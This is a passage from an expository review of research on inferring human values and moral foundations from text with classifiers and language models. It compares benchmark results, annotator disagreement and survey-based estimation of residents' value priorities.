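BERT's macro-averaged F1, which gives rare and common values the same weight, was 0.25 for the specific values and 0.34 for the 20 categories. A baseline that attaches every value to every argument averaged 0.16 and 0.28. The baseline's recall is always 1, and its precision equals the share f of arguments that express the value, so its F1 is 2f/(1 + f), or 0.40 for a value found in a quarter of arguments. BERT's advantage over the baseline on the categories was not statistically significant.

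Scores for individual values varied widely around the averages. BERT reached 0.81 for "have good health" and 0.78 for personal security, the category that contains it. Arguments that draw on the health value tend to mention health, illness or doctors, which makes it easy to spot. Scores were generally lower for rare values, and BERT had almost no examples of some of them to learn from. "Have loyalty towards friends" appeared in 0.3 per cent of the US arguments, or about 15 of them, and "be neat and tidy" didn't appear in the test set at all.

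### The ValueEval competition

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments for an international competition. The additions included comments from the Conference on the Future of Europe, an online EU consultation. They also included two sets that differed sharply from the rest, to test how well the systems handled them: 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings, and 80 from *New York Times* editorials about epidemics and vaccination.

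*ValueEval* (Kiesel, 2023) reports that thirty-nine teams took part. The winning team, named Adam Smith, combined several BERT-like models and reached an F1 of 0.56 on the 20 categories. The runners-up scored 0.55 and 0.54. Part of the improvement over the earlier 0.34 came from the extra data, since a standard BERT also did better on the larger collection.

The winning system's score fell to 0.40 on the religious text and 0.27 on the editorials. One likely reason is that writers can appeal to the same value in very different ways. "Be just" was a label for both a European's comment that nobody can blame the grandchildren of slave owners and an editorial's observation that courts had upheld broad state powers when epidemics threatened white Americans, though neither mentions justice. The 0.27 is a rough figure because it is based on only 80 arguments from the newspaper. Taking the best team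 for each category separately raises the average to 0.47, though some of that increase may be luck, since the best teams are picked after the scores are known.

A new source doesn't always cause such a drop. In the 2022 tests, the BERT model trained on US arguments scored between 0.37 and 0.41 on the categories for the African, Chinese and Indian arguments, slightly above its US score. Those sets were small and lacked many of the values, so the averages are hard to compare.

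### Using the circle to choose between labels

All these classifiers score each value separately. If a sentence scores just above the threshold for both dominance and caring, the classifier assigns both labels, although the two values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested whether the circle could help to choose between such labels. It used a newer model related to BERT and a later ValueEval dataset of about 74,000 sentences from whole documents.

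Their method leaves the trained classifier alone and changes how it turns probabilities into labels. The 19 values sit at equal intervals around the circle. Each possible set of labels for a sentence gets a score, and the set with the highest score wins:

score = Σ (margin of each label) + 0.1 × (neighbour weight of each pair) − 0.2 × (number of opposite pairs)

A label's margin is how far the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold for that value, in log-odds. The neighbour weight is largest for adjacent values and falls to zero beyond two steps. Opposite values are at least eight steps apart.

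Suppose a sentence has a margin of 1.2 for dominance and 0.15 for dependability, which lies opposite it on the circle. Dominance alone scores 1.2. The two together score 1.2 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 1.15, so the method drops dependability. If dependability's margin were 0.5, the pair would score 1.5 and the method would keep both labels. The method can therefore still report a real conflict when the evidence for both values is strong.

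The method changed the labels of only about 2.5 per cent of sentences and raised macro F1 from 0.293 to 0.294, a negligible gain. The labels fit the circle slightly better on a combined measure of how far wrong labels lay from right ones. A randomly shuffled circle produced almost no such improvement, so Schwartz's order contains some information about which mistakes are likely. But labels that fit a theory better aren't necessarily more accurate. People sometimes appeal to opposing values, so a stronger version of this correction could make writers look more consistent than they are.

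These F1 scores are much lower than the competition's 0.56, but the tasks differ. The competition used short, self-contained arguments, while half of the sentences in this dataset express no value. Some values are also rare, such as humility, which appears in 0.24 per cent of the sentences.

Yeste and Rosso also gave the task to Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger language model, with written definitions of the values and no training examples. It scored 0.243, and adding a description of the circle lowered the score to 0.240. The trained classifier had learned from about 45,000 sentences labelled the same way as the test sentences, so it had also learned the annotators' habits. Qwen2.5 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

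### Which values language models confuse

An average score doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, studied these mistakes using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They started with about 43,000 texts that two language models had labelled and kept the third or so on which the models agreed. They then chose the highest-scoring texts for each value, so the final set contains unusually clear cases.

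Two people then independently chose one value for each text. At least one of them picked the models' label for 95.0 per cent of texts, and both did so for 61.1 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it includes every text for which only one person picked that label. The two people agreed with each other on 62.4 per cent of texts, with a kappa of 0.58.

The researchers next had 20 other model versions name the three most fitting values for each text. The first choice matched the reference label in 68.3 per cent of cases, and one of the three matched in 89.2 per cent. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference label on 85.9 per cent of texts, compared with 78.1 per cent for the individual human judgments. This comparison somewhat favours the models because language models had produced the reference labels.

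About half of the wrong first choices were neighbours of the right value on the circle, twice the share expected from how often each model used each label. Several mistakes went mostly in one direction:

| Reference value | Models' wrong label | Share of the value's texts | Share for the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
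| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

When models mistook universalism for benevolence, they typically read a demand on behalf of everyone as kindness to particular people. This may be partly due to the prompt, which gave only the English names of the ten values. In ordinary English, "benevolence" includes kindness to strangers, whereas Schwartz restricts it to people one is close to. The human annotators could consult definitions. Adding definitions to the prompt might remove some of these errors, but the researchers didn't test this.

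Errors in one direction distort a value profile built by adding up labels, because they don't cancel out over thousands of posts the way random errors partly do. In this study, the models' combined profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The errors also differed between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. A person's profile could therefore change noticeably when a company switched models, even if the person had written nothing new.

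### Seven subjects on Twitter

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus is better suited to testing whether classifiers work across contexts, because it applies one list of values to several subjects. It contains 35,108 tweets about All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy, plus a set collected for research on hate speech. At least three annotators labelled each tweet either as nonmoral or with any of ten moral elements, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. A tweet kept the labels that at least half of its annotators chose. If no label met that threshold, the tweet counted as nonmoral, so "nonmoral" includes tweets in which every annotator saw a value but too few agreed on which one.

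Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, used the corpus to test what happens when a classifier is applied to a new subject. They treated each of the seven subjects in turn as the new one and the other six as the old ones. They trained BERT in four ways: on the old subjects only, on the new subject only, on the old subjects followed by the new one, and on all seven at once. They tested each version on the old and the new subjects. The table gives the averages over the seven rounds. In each cell, the first figure is micro F1, in which common labels count for more, and the second is macro F1.

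| Training | Score on the new subject | Score on the old subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Old subjects only | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.66 |
| New subject only | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.31 |
| Old subjects, then the new one | 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| All seven at once | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.66 |
| None (label everything nonmoral) | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.06 |

A classifier trained on six subjects and tested on a seventh scored about 8 points lower in micro F1 than one trained on the seventh alone, though the gap varied by subject. For Hurricane Sandy, the only natural disaster among the seven, the score was 0.49 instead of 0.65. The macro F1 scores were almost equal, probably because the other six subjects supplied more examples of rare values.

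A little new data was enough to recover the loss. The researchers took a classifier trained on the old subjects and trained it further on 10 per cent of the new subject's tweets, around 500. It then did as well on that subject as a classifier trained from scratch on 90 per cent of those tweets. This is the study's most useful result for a council or charity that can label 500 messages but not 5,000.

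The further training also made the classifier worse on the old subjects, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. With 10 per cent of the new tweets, micro F1 on those subjects fell by about 4 points and macro F1 by about 7. With the full set, macro F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The fall was largest, from 0.66 to 0.42, when the new subject was hate speech. That set has 4,509 nonmoral tweets and only four labelled as fairness, so training on it mostly taught the classifier to label tweets nonmoral. Training on all seven subjects at once avoided the forgetting, but that requires the old data.

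Some of the labels scored as wrong in these tests may not be errors. Depending on the type of training, between half and four-fifths of them had been chosen by at least one annotator who was outvoted. Such disagreement may be information about how people read a tweet, and a majority vote discards it.

Other researchers tried to reduce the loss on new subjects by giving some training examples more weight than others. *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022) reports improvements of up to 12.1 per cent on the same seven subjects and up to 5.3 per cent on new tweets about COVID-19 vaccines.

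### The words behind the decisions

The scores show that classifiers lose accuracy on a new subject, but they don't show what changed. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method that compares which words drive a classifier's decisions on two subjects.

Tomea first measures each word's impact with Shapley values, which come from game theory. It removes words from a tweet in every possible combination and records how the classifier's output changes. For an invented two-word message, "street mayhem", the classifier's probability of subversion might be 0.1 with neither word, 0.2 with "street" alone, 0.6 with "mayhem" alone and 0.8 with both. Adding "mayhem" raises the probability by 0.5 if "street" is absent and by 0.6 if it is present, so its impact is the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives "street" an impact of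 0.15. The two impacts add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

The method adds up each word's impacts over all the tweets on a subject, merges forms such as "riot" and "riots", and rescales the totals to make them comparable between subjects. This gives a ranked vocabulary for each moral element on each subject. To compare two subjects on one moral element, Tomea takes the n words that appear in both vocabularies, lists their impacts for each subject, and divides the Euclidean distance between the two lists by n. The overall distance between the subjects is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for the ten elements.

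All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter were one of the closest pairs. "Equality" had a high impact on fairness in both. They differed most on subversion and authority. In All Lives Matter tweets, words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" had a high impact on subversion, while in Black Lives Matter tweets words such as "encourage" and "defiance" did. Liscio and colleagues interpret this as a difference in attitude, with All Lives Matter tweets condemning subversion and Black Lives Matter tweets encouraging it.

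If they are right, the same label covers two nearly opposite positions in different contexts. Rankings based on counts of these labels would show similar moral concerns for two people who each posted ten "subversion" tweets, even if one wanted order restored and the other wanted people to resist. But the evidence is only illustrative, because the researchers chose a few words from vocabularies of thousands, and a word's impact on a classifier doesn't establish what the people who used it meant.

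In a more systematic test, they showed 159 crowd workers pictures of the ten highest-impact words for an element on three subjects and asked which two subjects were most alike. The correlation between the workers' answers and Tomea's distances averaged 0.4, but it was 0.74 for fairness and about zero for purity, so the method may be more reliable for some elements than for others.

The distances correlated more strongly, at −0.79, with how well a classifier trained on one subject did on another, with lower scores for subjects that were further apart. The relation held for five of the seven subjects but reversed for the Baltimore protests and hate speech, where the classifiers were already poor. Each classifier had also trained on the other six subjects before its final one, so its scores on them partly measure what it had retained. Tomea needs labelled tweets and a trained classifier for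 both subjects, so it can't be used to predict how well a classifier will do on a new subject until people have labelled some tweets about it.

### Language models against human annotators

The BERT results are now dated, because researchers can ask a general language model which foundations a text expresses without training it on labelled tweets. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared three such models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) with human annotators. They used the Twitter corpus, a similar collection from Reddit, and a collection of news articles, with more than 250,000 human annotations in total.

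A Bayesian model, rather than a majority vote, combined the annotators' labels. It simultaneously estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be right. Suppose 20 per cent of tweets express care, and three annotators each mark care in half the tweets that express it and in 5 per cent of those that don't. One says yes and two say no. If care is present, the chance of this pattern is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If it is absent, the chance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045. After weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8, the probability that the tweet expresses care is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.036), or about 41 per cent, whereas a majority vote would simply have recorded that it doesn't.

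Measured against these estimates, the language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4 per cent of the cases in which a foundation was present, while humans missed 52.7 per cent. The models raised more false alarms, at 16.1 per cent against 10.1 per cent for humans. They ranked only near the middle when deciding whether a tweet had any moral content.

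These error rates still produce many wrong labels when a value is rare. If 50 of 1,000 tweets express purity, a model with the average error rates would find 40 of them and wrongly flag about 153 others, so roughly four out of five of its purity labels would be wrong. A typical annotator would give 24 correct labels and 96 wrong ones, a similar share of errors, and would miss about half of the tweets that express purity.

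The method also has weaknesses. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the pool as one more annotator, so its answers influenced the estimate of the truth. The estimate also assumes that annotators err independently. If most people overlook a subtle appeal to authority, the calculation may treat it as absent, and if a model reads too much into a text, the calculation may not fully correct for that. The researchers give examples of texts that no human annotator had labelled as moral but for which they think Claude was right. One is a complaint about a therapist who broke a patient's confidence, for which Claude marked all five foundations. Each label can be defended, but marking all five doesn't show which foundation matters most to the writer.

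### Whether the transfer problem has gone

The large models have removed part of the problem, because researchers no longer have to label hundreds of tweets to get usable results on a new subject. A model that isn't retrained also can't lose accuracy on old subjects. In Skorski and Landowska's tests, accuracy averaged between 81 and 84 per cent on Twitter, Reddit and news, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally.

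Trained classifiers, by contrast, still perform poorly on text unlike their training data. The 2022 tests covered seven subjects, but all the text came from Twitter, as *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) points out. Applying a classifier to a new site can be harder than applying it to a new subject. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes early results on transfer between Twitter and Reddit as encouraging. But in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), classifiers trained on Twitter found only 4 per cent of the care labels on Reddit and 1 to 2 per cent of the authority labels.

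*MoVa* (2025), a set of prompts for classifying morals and values with language models, scored 0.03 to 0.25 higher in F1 when the prompts covered all the foundations together rather than one at a time. Mformer remained the best of the trained classifiers on the kinds of text it had trained on, so labelled data is still useful despite the progress in prompting.

Some of the problem may also just be hidden. Skorski and Landowska report results for the whole Twitter corpus, not for each of its seven subjects. BERT's average of 0.65 on new subjects looked respectable but included 0.49 for Hurricane Sandy, and the language models' averages could contain a similar gap. The Twitter corpus has also been public since 2020 and the Reddit one since 2022, so the models may have been trained on some of the texts, and possibly the labels. A subject that became prominent only after a model's training ended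 would be a fairer test.

Even a correct label can hide a difference in meaning. A language model that labelled both the All Lives Matter and the Black Lives Matter tweets as subversion would be scored as correct, because the annotators chose that label. But unless someone asked it to explain, it would be no better than BERT at showing that the two groups meant different things by subversion.

Uneven accuracy also makes it harder to tell whether people's priorities change with context. Suppose a woman writes 100 posts about a hurricane and 100 about an election, and expresses care in 20 of each. If a model detects 80 per cent of the hurricane posts that express care and 50 per cent of the election posts that do, it will count 16 and 10. She will seem to care less about others when she writes about the election, but the difference comes entirely from the model's accuracy. Researchers need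 to know the error rates for each subject before they interpret such a difference as a change in priorities.

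## When readers see different values in the same post

A value classifier's error rate is usually measured against the label most annotators chose, which works badly if careful readers see different values in the same text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, measured how much readers differ by having 1,079 Americans rate posts from X (formerly Twitter) for Schwartz's 19 narrower values.

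Readers of the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" all agreed that it strongly expresses universal concern, the part of universalism about equality and justice, and that it doesn't express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging people, while others saw much less humility in it. The study defined humility as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which doesn't settle which reading is right.

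### How the annotators rated the posts

The posts came from the feeds of 281 X users, recruited to match the US population in age, ethnicity, gender and party. GPT-4o removed posts that made no sense out of context or contained explicit material. It also roughly rated the values in the remaining posts, so that the researchers could select extra posts expressing rare values. The final set had 5,211 posts.

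The annotators first did a short training on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and could continue only after choosing the right answers. They then took a screening test of four more posts, which in an earlier study had clearly contained or clearly lacked one of two values, self-directed action or face (protecting one's public image). Anyone who got fewer than two right had to leave. The test was lenient, because someone guessing at random would pass 69 per cent of the time if each post amounted to a yes-or-no question.

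Each remaining annotator rated 30 posts, for a total of 32,370 annotations and a median of six annotators per post. To avoid asking 19 questions about every post, the researchers used a branching questionnaire. Annotators started with broad groups of values and saw questions about the narrower values in a group only if they had marked that group as expressed. Ratings ran from 0 to 6.

Branching the questions saves time, but an early "no" to a group of values leaves every value in that group at zero. In one post, a newly drafted American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator wrote that it is important to thank those who inspire us, and another wrote that the post was about the player's success. If the second annotator said no to the group that contains benevolence, a single difference in emphasis became a difference on several values.

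### Agreement with one person's ratings

For each post, the researchers compared an annotator's 19 ratings with another set of ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation. These are the averages:

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The consensus (everyone else's average, rounded) | 0.260 |
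| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

These correlations are all low, partly because most ratings are zero. Suppose two annotators both give a post 3 for caring and 0 for everything else. Their correlation is 1. If one of them also gives 3 for dependability, it falls to 0.69. If one gives a 3 only to caring and the other only to dependability, it is −0.06, even though they agree on the other 17 values and caring and dependability are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. If both annotators rate every value 0, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined and drops out of the average.

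Epstein and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare the rows. Their other measure is easier to interpret. On the scale from 0 to 6, individual annotators were on average 1.11 points from the consensus, and the fine-tuned model was 0.76 points from it.

Predicting a person better than another person does is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's ratings include slips and quirks that largely cancel out in an average. The fine-tuned model learned from average ratings of the 600 posts with the most agreement, out of 1,000 candidates, and it did about as well as the average of eight or more people. If ratings are simply a shared reading plus random noise, the correlation between two people is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared reading. A perfect estimate of that reading would correlate with each person at the square root of this fraction, √0.201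 or about 0.45. This is only a rough guide for ratings with so many zeros, but it suggests that a model could do better than 0.334 without knowing anything about the individual.

### Predicting one reader from 25 questions

The personalised model also uses each annotator's answers to 25 calibration questions, which the researchers chose because people disagree on them. To find these questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts for all 19 values. They put the ratings in a table with 570 rows, one for each combination of post and value, and 51 columns, one for each person. They then subtracted each row's average so that only the disagreement remained. For example, if only three people had rated a post for caring, ratings of 0, 2 and 4 would become −2, 0 and 2.

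A principal component analysis then identified patterns in these deviations. Each component is a typical way of differing from the average, with a weight for each of the 570 combinations. The first 25 components accounted for 86 per cent of the disagreement, and the combination with the largest weight in each became a question. One question asks how far a post about getting the nice plates out for the holidays reflects hedonism. With 51 people there can be at most 50 components, so needing 25 suggests that readers don't fall into a few simple types.

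Everyone in the main study answered the 25 questions. The researchers then trained one random forest per value, each of which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each forest predicts a person's rating of a post from that person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post. A tree for caring might first check whether the fine-tuned model rated the post above 2 for caring, and then whether the person saw caring in a calibration post about health care for veterans.

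The personalised model raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using each person's answers. The forests learned from individual ratings of 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned model from 600, so the extra data may have helped too. Giving the forests somebody else's answers would show how much the right person's answers matter. The test also used new posts rated by the same people. Someone's 25 answers nearly identify them, so the forests could have learned the habits of particular annotators and might do worse for someone new.

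Methods that predict each person's ratings may work least well for people with unusual readings. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 such methods on 46 datasets, covering qualities such as politeness and hate speech. The more a person disagreed with others, the worse the predictions were. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 0.025 to the normalised squared error, equivalent to 0.9 squared points on a scale from 0 to 6. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. Some of these people probably answered carelessly, which no method can predict. But others may read texts in a rare and consistent way, in which case the methods would be failing the people for whom personalisation matters most.

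### Why caring looks more disputed than personal security

Caring and humility were the most disputed values in the X study, and personal security was the least disputed. The table shows how far annotators were from one another's average for six of the values, next to the average rating on posts that the researchers had not picked for that value:

| Value | Average distance from the others | Average rating |
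|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| Achievement | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.21 |

All 19 values fall in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, as one would expect if rarity caused most of the difference. Suppose annotators rated posts at random without reading them. If each had a 5 per cent chance of giving a 3 for some value and otherwise gave 0, their ratings would differ from the mean by 0.29 points on average. With a 40 per cent chance, they would differ by 1.44 points. The first value would look much less disputed only because annotators gave it a 3 less often.

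Rarity could therefore explain nearly all of personal security's low figure. The value may still be easy to recognise in posts, as it was for BERT in the argument data, but showing this would require a measure that corrects for chance.

There is better evidence that humility is hard to identify. For the other 18 values, people gave higher ratings to the posts that GPT-4o had flagged in advance than to the rest, but for humility the two groups averaged 1.43 and 1.35, which is not a significant difference.

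### Readers who see their own values

For 8 of the 19 values, annotators who cared more about the value were more likely to see it in a post. These were achievement, dominance, resources, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything, including their own values, a habit that researchers correct for in the PVQ.

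If annotators project their own values onto the posts they label, any profile of the writer's values inferred from those labels would be distorted. An ambitious annotator, for example, would make a woman seem more ambitious than she is. Using many annotators would reduce this error, unless the group as a whole is unusually ambitious.

### Error or a different reading

There are two main views of disagreement between annotators. One is that it is mostly error, because people get tired, misread the instructions or click the wrong box, and that averaging their answers removes most of the mistakes. The other, perspectivism, is that some disagreement reflects real differences in how people read, so researchers should keep each person's labels and try to predict them individually, as Epstein and colleagues do.

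The X study has a good example in support of perspectivism. A post warned that a strong solar storm would reach the Earth that night. One annotator thought it was a "great post to give others information" and saw concern for other people in it. Another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. Neither made a mistake, since the first was responding to the writer's act of warning people and the second to the event the writer described. Averaging their answers would give a moderate amount of each value, which doesn't match either reading.

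But low agreement has other causes too. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of bad labels. If annotators are labeling posts for humility, one may have ignored the definition (error), or the definition may be too vague (ambiguity). The post may contain too little information for anyone to judge (impossibility), or the answer may depend on the annotator's own beliefs (subjectivity). The annotator may also be unsuitable for the task, such as a chatbot in a survey of human opinion (identity). Perspectivism is mainly about subjectivity. The usual remedy for ambiguity is a better definition, and the usual remedy for error is more training or different annotators.

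Asking the same person twice can separate random error from a stable reading, because a considered reading should recur and a slip probably won't. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check, and the X study doesn't report one either.

The few results available differ on whether disagreement between readers is stable. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences about procurement into categories. They repeated their own label 71 to 90 per cent of the time, but agreement between experts had a kappa of only 0.28. The percentages aren't corrected for chance, as kappa is, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it still suggests that the experts differed in stable ways. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were,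 and at first no two annotators' ratings correlated above 0.24. When two of them rated 250 of the texts again, their new ratings correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new ratings correlated with their own earlier ones. Much of the original disagreement therefore wasn't stable. Neither study was about values, so together they show only that both stable and unstable disagreement occur.

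### Predicting the disputed texts and the readers

If disagreement came only from random slips, nobody could predict which texts would cause it. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which ValueEval arguments would. One of these arguments favours a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas. A reader they call Alice links it to universalism, since more parties give everyone a fairer chance. Another, Bob, links it to achievement and personal security, since more parties may solve problems better and so make people safer.

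The researchers used the eight most common values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. An argument was disputed for a value if at least one of the four differed from the rest. The researchers tried to predict disputes in two ways. They trained models to predict each annotator's labels and flagged arguments where the predictions differed, and they trained other models directly on which arguments had been disputed. The direct models reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the annotator models and 0.51 for random guessing. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers could use paraphrases to balance the training data only for the direct models.

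The direct models' success is evidence that the disagreements weren't all due to carelessness, since they clustered on recognisable kinds of argument. But it doesn't show that Alice and Bob read consistently differently from each other. People would also disagree predictably about vague arguments if each of them picked a reading more or less at random. The annotator models, which should have captured personal ways of reading, did badly. Homayounirad and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure mixes real differences with noise.

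They suggest that values tied to personal interests, such as achievement, are naturally more subjective. The X study doesn't support this. Readers disagreed more about achievement than dependability in the arguments, but less on X. How often a value comes up in the texts may matter more than its type.

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) had more success with individual readers. Five computer science students labelled 50 of the written reasons from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey with Schwartz values. Their agreement was almost exactly at chance level (kappa = 0.014). They also labelled each text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (the "SEAT" of the title). The researchers then had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each student's value labels with and without that student's other labels.

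Without these labels, F1 averaged 0.217. Adding a single kind, such as emotion, generally didn't help. Using all four kinds together, for the text in question and a few similar texts, raised every student's score. At best, one student's score rose from 0.230 to 0.298 and another's from 0.228 to 0.444. The second student knew more about value theory and may have labelled more systematically.

This is the most direct evidence here that how a person reads values in a text is connected to how they read it in other respects, but it is very limited. The study covered only five people and 50 texts, and did not include a test in which the model received another student's labels. Careful labels for a text's emotion and topic might help a small model find the text's values equally well whoever wrote them, in which case the improvement would have nothing to do with personal readings.

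### What clearer instructions can fix

Other evidence suggests much disagreement comes from the texts and instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study with the same instructions, and 165 crowd workers labelled smaller samples.

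Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The rarity of positive labels also affected alpha here. In four studies where fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive, alpha was below 0.45 even though people agreed more than 85 per cent of the time. All the models except the oldest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

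People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched a third person on 89 per cent of the texts where the other two people agreed, but on only 66 per cent of those where the two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. Models have no upbringing or political loyalties, so differences in life experience can't easily explain why they split on the same texts as people. The text or the instructions more likely left the answer open.

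The researchers then rewrote the instructions for identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. This is a large increase, but it comes from a single task, and the researchers applied the new instructions themselves, to texts they had already labelled.

Clear rules can also create agreement by limiting everyone to one reading. The X study could have defined humility as modesty about oneself and told annotators to ignore reminders to be modest about others. The annotators would probably have agreed more about the disability post. Some readers would still find the post humbling, but the data would no longer include their reading. Such a rule suits a researcher who wants to count one kind of statement, but not one who wants to know how an audience understands a post.

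Error, vague labeling rules and real differences between readers all contribute to disagreement about values, but current studies don't show how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for vague rules. It is plausible that individual readers also interpret posts in consistent ways of their own, but testing this requires studies that ask the same people twice and check whether a person's own data predicts their labels better than someone else's data does.

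### The same verdict for different reasons

Agreement can be misleading too. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected moral judgments on 500 short cases from people and language models. For some cases, they also asked which moral principles lay behind the judgment, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises or showing respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the verdicts.

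People and models agreed much less on principles. The overlap between a person's principles and a model's (the number both chose divided by the number either chose) averaged 0.350 for everyday moral cases and 0.235 for cases about duties and excuses.

In one of the duty cases, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at the toll booth and says no, because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since a thief has to pay the toll like anyone else. All the models chose "morally wrong", apparently because of the theft. Across the duty cases, people most often chose "irrelevant", while the models most often chose "morally wrong". People cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle, but the models rarely cited it.

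These differences are systematic, but the gap between people and models is smaller than the overlap scores suggest. People's overlap with one another was only 0.420 for everyday cases and 0.265 for duties, so two people who agree on a verdict often give different reasons too. The principles were options on a form, and a model's choice may not reflect what produced its verdict.

In value inference, a verdict is like a preference, while a principle is closer to a value. Correctly predicting that a resident will oppose wind turbines doesn't confirm a model's inference that she cares about the landscape, because she may be worried about noise or the price of her house. If the council offered to put the turbines out at sea, the landscape explanation would lead to a different prediction from the other two.

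### What a human label can validate

One reader's labels can test whether a model predicts that reader, though no model can be expected to match those labels more closely than the reader would when labeling the same posts again. Majority labels can test whether a model predicts the typical reader in a group, provided the group's agreement is clearly above chance. Agreement among the five students was barely above chance (kappa = 0.014), so there is hardly a typical reading to predict.

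When readers disagree about whether texts express a value, it is better to report a range than to force a decision. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all the disputed texts first as not expressing the value, then as expressing it. Suppose 20 of a woman's 100 posts about a hurricane clearly express care and another 15 are disputed. Care then appears in 20 to 35 per cent of them. If the range for her posts about an election is 8 to 15 per cent, the difference doesn't depend on how anyone settles the disputed posts. If the election range is 12 to 25 per cent, the two ranges overlap, and the apparent difference may come from how the disputed posts were labelled.

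Readers' labels cannot establish what a writer values, as was also true of the arguments that crowd workers wrote for IBM. Readers were unanimous that "Not all disabilities are visible!" expresses concern for equality, which is good evidence of what the post communicates. But the writer may have posted it out of deep concern for equality, or because someone had told them off for using a disabled parking space.

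## Estimating one person's priorities from choices and stated reasons

Unlike a post on X, the energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân recorded what people chose when they had to give something up, as well as what they wrote. It was one of the two surveys on which researchers tested Axies. In April and May 2020, 1,376 residents each had 100 points to divide among six options for the municipality's energy policy. They could explain each choice, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 reasons in total. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used these answers in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* to estimate how each resident ranked five values.

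The survey was a participatory value evaluation (PVE), an online consultation that puts citizens in roughly the position of a policy maker. They have limited points to divide among the options, so giving more to one means giving less to another. The lockdown survey was also a PVE. In Súdwest-Fryslân, the organisers developed the options with 45 citizens.

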